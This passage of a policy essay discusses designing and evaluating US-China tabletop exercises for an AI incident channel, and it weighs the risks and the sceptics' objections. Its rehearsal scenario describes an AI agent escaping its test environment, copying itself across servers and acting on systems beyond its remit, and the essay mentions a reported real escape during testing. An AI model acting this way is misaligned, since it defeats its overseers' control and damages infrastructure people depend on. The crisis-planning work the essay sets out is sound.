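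The criteria are also where the unofficial work's influence would be easiest to detect. If the governments publish a reporting threshold, researchers can compare it with the dated definitions and tiers from Dubai and Munich. A close match on an unusual point would be evidence that ideas passed from the dialogues to the governments, much as the Obninsk and Arti stations were for nuclear testing.

Neither government seems in a hurry to move from there to binding limits. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress AI. China supports international rules but wants the United Nations to be the main forum for them, a position a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated in Xinhua's *China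 is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). An expert group that proposed a bilateral limit would have to persuade Washington to accept a limit and Beijing to negotiate it outside the United Nations.

The incident channel could still produce better evidence about intentions than the declarations have. A government that warned its rival about a failure in one of its own laboratories would reveal a weakness, embarrass a company and perhaps invite new accusations. A state that meant to hide its accidents would be reluctant to accept those consequences. The rival would therefore learn more from the first honest warning than from another joint statement about human control, unless it already knew about the failure.

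## How to run an exercise that can work and be tested

The two governments could rehearse such a warning before they have to send a real one. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that in May 2026 Xiao suggested "joint or parallel scenario exercises" on AI risks. The incident channel agreed in September, which still had no published rules in mid-November, gives such an exercise a practical purpose. An exercise could aim for a more accurate view of the shared danger and a document that officials can use.

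### Design choices

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) explains that the official talks in Geneva in 2024 suffered because American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. An incident exercise also needs company staff, because a company will probably be the first to know that its system has misbehaved. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which companies and universities know the most about advanced AI but only governments can make policy.

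A delegation of eight might have three engineers (two of them from AI companies), someone who runs a port or power grid, two specialists in crisis diplomacy, and two recently retired officials whose former colleagues still take their calls. Company staff have trade secrets to protect, though, and researchers may worry that attending will make later travel harder. Xiao recommends meeting online or in third countries. Including serving officials improves access to government but limits how freely people can explore ideas. Organisers can ease this problem by inviting them only for the last afternoon, after the others have had time to explore.

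The two sides can run an exercise in parallel, each working through the same scenario at home and then exchanging written decisions. Officials can then take part without permission to meet a rival. But a government can edit its answers before sending them, and the other side can't ask about a puzzling answer until later. The two delegations already publish their views together in collections such as Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, and a parallel exercise would let them compare decisions as well.

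Having other people play the rival is even easier. Participants did this in Washington in April 2025, in an exercise about a possible loss of control described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Like other one-sided games, it can't show how the real rival would respond. If the rivals can meet, two days are enough for separate teams to play the crisis, as in Bahrain, and for mixed teams to write a procedure afterwards.

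A rehearsal of the incident channel would work better with real countries and invented companies than with invented countries, because participants need to find out which real office would send a warning and which would receive it. Invented countries may help people speak freely about war. With real countries, participants may defend their government's record, and a leaked scenario could look like an accusation, so both sides should write it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has warned that China would not accept risk frameworks that the United States defines alone.

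*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) lists several subjects that experts can discuss with little risk of spreading dangerous knowledge or revealing how capable a country's systems are, such as lessons from outside audits of AI models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would start with how to test models for extreme risks. A co-founder of Anthropic has said that a Shanghai laboratory's tests for such risks gave results similar to his company's. Kyle Chan suggests beginning with incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But these safer subjects leave out the main disputes, such as chip controls and military plans.

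Repeating the exercise would give people practice, though under the earlier model it would add little evidence about either government's intentions. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* recommends funding the same participants for several years, because early meetings may produce only an exchange of information. It puts the usual cost at $100,000 to $300,000 a session. Founders Pledge has helped fund several such dialogues, including the one between Brookings and Tsinghua, so it is not a neutral judge of their value. A fixed group can lose touch with the people who would run the channel. Replacing about a third of the participants each time would reduce that risk, though newcomers would need time to learn.

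Organizers also need a way to bring the results into official talks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies and foreign partners and planned to put the lessons into a playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing official dialogue that would agree on definitions and notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. That dialogue could also consider the results of an exercise.

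Until such a body exists, a named official in each government should receive the same text on the same day, because Cuhadar found that ideas sometimes reached only one side. Participants who know that officials are waiting for a text may start bargaining over its wording, so they should not draft anything together on the first day.

### How an exercise can do harm

A participant may lie about their government's intentions, or unknowingly repeat a lie. Founders Pledge recommends that organisers ask for evidence, record which claims came without any, and debrief participants about what to believe. This works for facts that someone can check, such as a model's score on a public test, but not for what a leader plans to do. Rivals can also disbelieve true statements. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons, Soviet leaders apparently suspected a trick, and went on to run the largest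 biological weapons programme in history.

Both sides will also gather intelligence. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, said publicly that AI talks help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Organisers should warn participants that anything they say may reach the other government. No briefing can stop even careful people from giving something away through the questions they ask and the colleagues they defer to.

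Discussing safety could spread dangerous capabilities. Guest and Williams give the example of training a model on people's feedback, which makes it safer but also more useful, including for military work. To reduce this risk, the organizers should write a scenario that describes what an attack does but not how to carry it out, and have a technical reviewer from each country check it beforehand. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* points out that the two countries also don't need to share source code, classified data or a model's *weights*, the numbers a developer would need to copy it. But reviewers can't always predict which safety idea will help a weapons designer, and participants may reveal too much because they believe openness builds trust.

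Participants may learn how to exploit the other side's restraint. Suppose the American team says it would wait a day for an explanation before responding to a suspected attack. A Chinese planner would then know that disguising an attack as a malfunction could delay the response by a day. The exercise should therefore rehearse warnings and repairs and leave out decisions about retaliation. Even then, an observer could learn how long the other side's engineers take to tell an accident from an attack.

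Talks can also become a substitute for action. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, notes that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, such as looking responsible or delaying binding rules. Organisers could end or redesign the series if neither government has used the results within a year. But ending a dialogue can look hostile, and a government can praise a document without using it. During that year, each country should adopt its own safety measures without waiting for the other, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action.

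### The case against talking to Beijing

Sceptics can point to the poor record of U.S.-China channels and agreements. Elmgren and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Beijing did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Beijing has also suspended talks to punish Washington, and each new channel gives it another to suspend. Kimmel adds that a 2015 agreement against hacking to steal commercial secrets was short-lived and impossible to enforce.

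A sceptic could also argue that the exchange is lopsided, because American scholars can criticise their government openly and Chinese scholars can't. On this view, Beijing would learn how Americans behave in a crisis, while Washington would get a form that Chinese officials won't fill in during a real one.

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, accepts many of these complaints but thinks cooperation can still work on dangers that threaten both countries. This argument is most convincing for a narrow exercise, which requires no pause in AI development and no concession on chips, so China would gain little by dragging it out. The exercise also tests the sceptics' doubts, because if the Chinese side can't or won't say who would answer a warning, Washington can find that out before it relies on the channel. According to War on the Rocks, the United States and the Soviet Union used their own hotline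 dozens of times despite their deep distrust of each other.

The sceptics are still right that a good rehearsal would not prove Beijing will answer in a real crisis. Nor could it make either side keep a promise it would gain from breaking. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to limit AI training. Because they expect little trust, they rely on tracking AI chips and monitoring their use, which no exercise can replace.

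People with experience of such talks disagree about how much is possible. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial AI dialogues or AI safety to rate twelve subjects from 1 to 5. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every subject. The officials may know better, or they may be generalising from disputes that were harder to settle. The sample is too small to show which, and most of the thirteen people were Kimmel's own contacts.

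### Rehearsing the incident channel

Suppose eight Americans and eight Chinese meet in Singapore for two days. In the scenario, an American start-up has built an AI agent that repairs industrial software. The agent is built on a Chinese model that anyone can download. It gets out of its test environment and starts attempting repairs on systems it finds online. A container port in eastern China and a freight railway in Ohio stop working.

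Xiao describes a similar real incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a Chinese open-source model helped contain it.

The facilitators secretly draw lots to decide whether the agent escaped by accident or criminals released it. If the cause were always an accident, participants might learn to expect innocent explanations, which would be a bad habit in a real crisis. The teams receive different information as the day goes on.

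| Time in the scenario | The American team | The Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The railway has stopped, and the start-up admits it lost track of an agent overnight | The port has stopped, and the commands came from servers an American company rents |
| 10:00 | The start-up's records show how to recognise the agent, but also reveal an embarrassing security failure | Engineers find copies on 40 servers, and new ones appear when they delete one |
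| 14:00 | The start-up can switch off every copy at once if it has a full list of servers | Newspapers blame an American cyberattack, and engineers find a flaw at the port that outsiders don't know about |

Neither team can stop the agent alone, because the Americans have the switch and the Chinese have the list of servers. Each also has a reason to keep quiet. The exercise would run as follows:

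1. On the first morning, the teams sit in separate rooms and read the 08:00 information. They have 45 minutes to decide whether this is a reportable incident, who has the authority to send a warning, and what to write. Each player also privately estimates the chance that the other government is responsible.
2. The facilitators deliver the messages, one of them an hour late and without explanation. Each team writes down what it thinks the other's message, or silence, meant.
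3. The teams do the same with the 10:00 and 14:00 information. They decide whether to share the records and the list of servers, ask for help, or say anything in public.
4. Late in the afternoon, everyone meets to compare what each message meant with how the other team understood it.
5. On the second morning, mixed groups write a message template and test it on a new incident, such as the failure of a hospital's computers.
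6. In the afternoon, officials from both governments question the participants and take away the results, including any objections.

Deciding which events the channel should cover comes first and may be the hardest decision. Elmgren and Koh would limit it to events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. A port that stops operating for two hours might not qualify. Participants in three European exercises had similar trouble deciding when AI-enabled cyberattacks become a national crisis, according to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

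The teams would also have to settle who sends the warning. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department for the US, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the foreign ministry for China, with help from its internet regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts. A call on the existing military telephone link also needs 48 hours' notice, and the port could be closed for all of that time.

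The private estimates would show which messages persuade the players. Suppose a Chinese player thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the American government is responsible. A simple denial should barely change that estimate, as in the earlier role-play about the dead pilot. Accurate technical records are better evidence, since Chinese engineers can check them against the copies they have found. If an innocent government would hand them over 80 percent of the time and a guilty one 20 percent, receiving them should lower the estimate to about 14 percent.

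The template should keep to facts and leave blame for other channels, as Elmgren and Koh recommend. It could ask for:

- when the sender noticed the problem
- what the AI system is doing and which services it has disrupted
- how the recipient can recognise it on its own networks
- what the sender has tried, and whether it worked
- what the sender doesn't yet know, including the cause
- what help the sender wants, who will take the reply, and when the next message will come

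Each side would also list the facts it would share within an hour, within a day, or not at all. The Americans might offer the agent's identifying marks within an hour and the test records within a day if the company agrees, but withhold the company's source code. The Chinese might offer the list of servers within an hour but keep the flaw at the port secret. Like the separate glossaries, the two lists would show where the sides disagree. Officials could start drafting the channel's rules from the items that appear on both lists.

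### How to find out whether it worked

Participants should privately answer the same questions before the exercise, just after it and six months later. To measure perceived threat, organisers could ask how likely the rival government is to attack the participant's country's infrastructure in the next five years. To measure belief in the rival's good faith, they could ask whether it would keep an AI agreement that it could profitably break in secret. Questions about shared danger should cover accidents in the participant's own country's laboratories as well as the rival's, because fear of the rival's laboratories alone would not encourage restraint. Organisers could also ask how bad it would be to come second in AI, to check whether the exercise had made participants more afraid of losing the race.

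Participants could also guess the other side's answers, which would test whether they understood their rivals better. A university in a neutral country should hold the answers and publish only totals. Some participants may still give the official line because they can't be certain their answers will stay private.

The organisers should find 32 suitable people, 16 from each country, and choose half at random to attend. The rest would answer the same questions at the same times and attend a later exercise. The difference between the changes in the two groups' answers is the best estimate of the exercise's effect. Influential people may refuse to let a lottery decide whether they attend. The organisers would then have to compare those who attend with people in similar jobs who gave similar answers at the start, which is weaker evidence, as in the Sri Lankan study.

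Even with a lottery, researchers could detect only a large effect from one exercise. Suppose the changes in a ten-point rating have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 16 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between groups is 2 × √(1/16 + 1/16), or about 0.7 points. An effect would have to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or about 2 points, for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is larger than the average effect in research on contact between groups.

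The figure rises to 2.8 points for the Americans or the Chinese alone. But an overall average could hide opposite effects on the two nationalities, like those perspective-taking had on the two publics. Five exercises with 80 people in each group would lower the figure to about 0.9. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because people at the same meeting influence one another.

To test whether governments take up ideas from the exercise, the organisers should deposit a dated copy of its template. They should also record where each idea came from, since officials sometimes use unofficial meetings to try out their own ideas. The people who didn't attend could write templates for the same incident at home. Coders would then search both governments' later texts for each idea, without knowing which group produced it. If 4 of 10 ideas found only in the exercise's template appear, and 3 of 10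 found only in the other templates do too, the matching ideas are probably common sense. If the same 4 appear but none from the other templates do, it is much more likely that the governments took them from the exercise.

Researchers could already try a simpler version of this search on the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' published recommendations from its digital economy dialogue, because the text has a date and a list of participants.

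Both institutions should publish the evaluation plan in advance and promise to release the results whatever they are. Founders Pledge admits that self-promotion makes some claims about past dialogues hard to evaluate. Funders could hold back the last payment until the results are out. However, some institutions may refuse to join if a failure will become public.

No evaluation of this kind could show that an exercise had prevented a crisis. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, explains that most crisis communications are classified and that nobody can rerun history without the hotline. Participants' ratings can't show what their leaders believe. A government might also use the template in secret, so finding none of its ideas in official texts would not prove the exercise failed.
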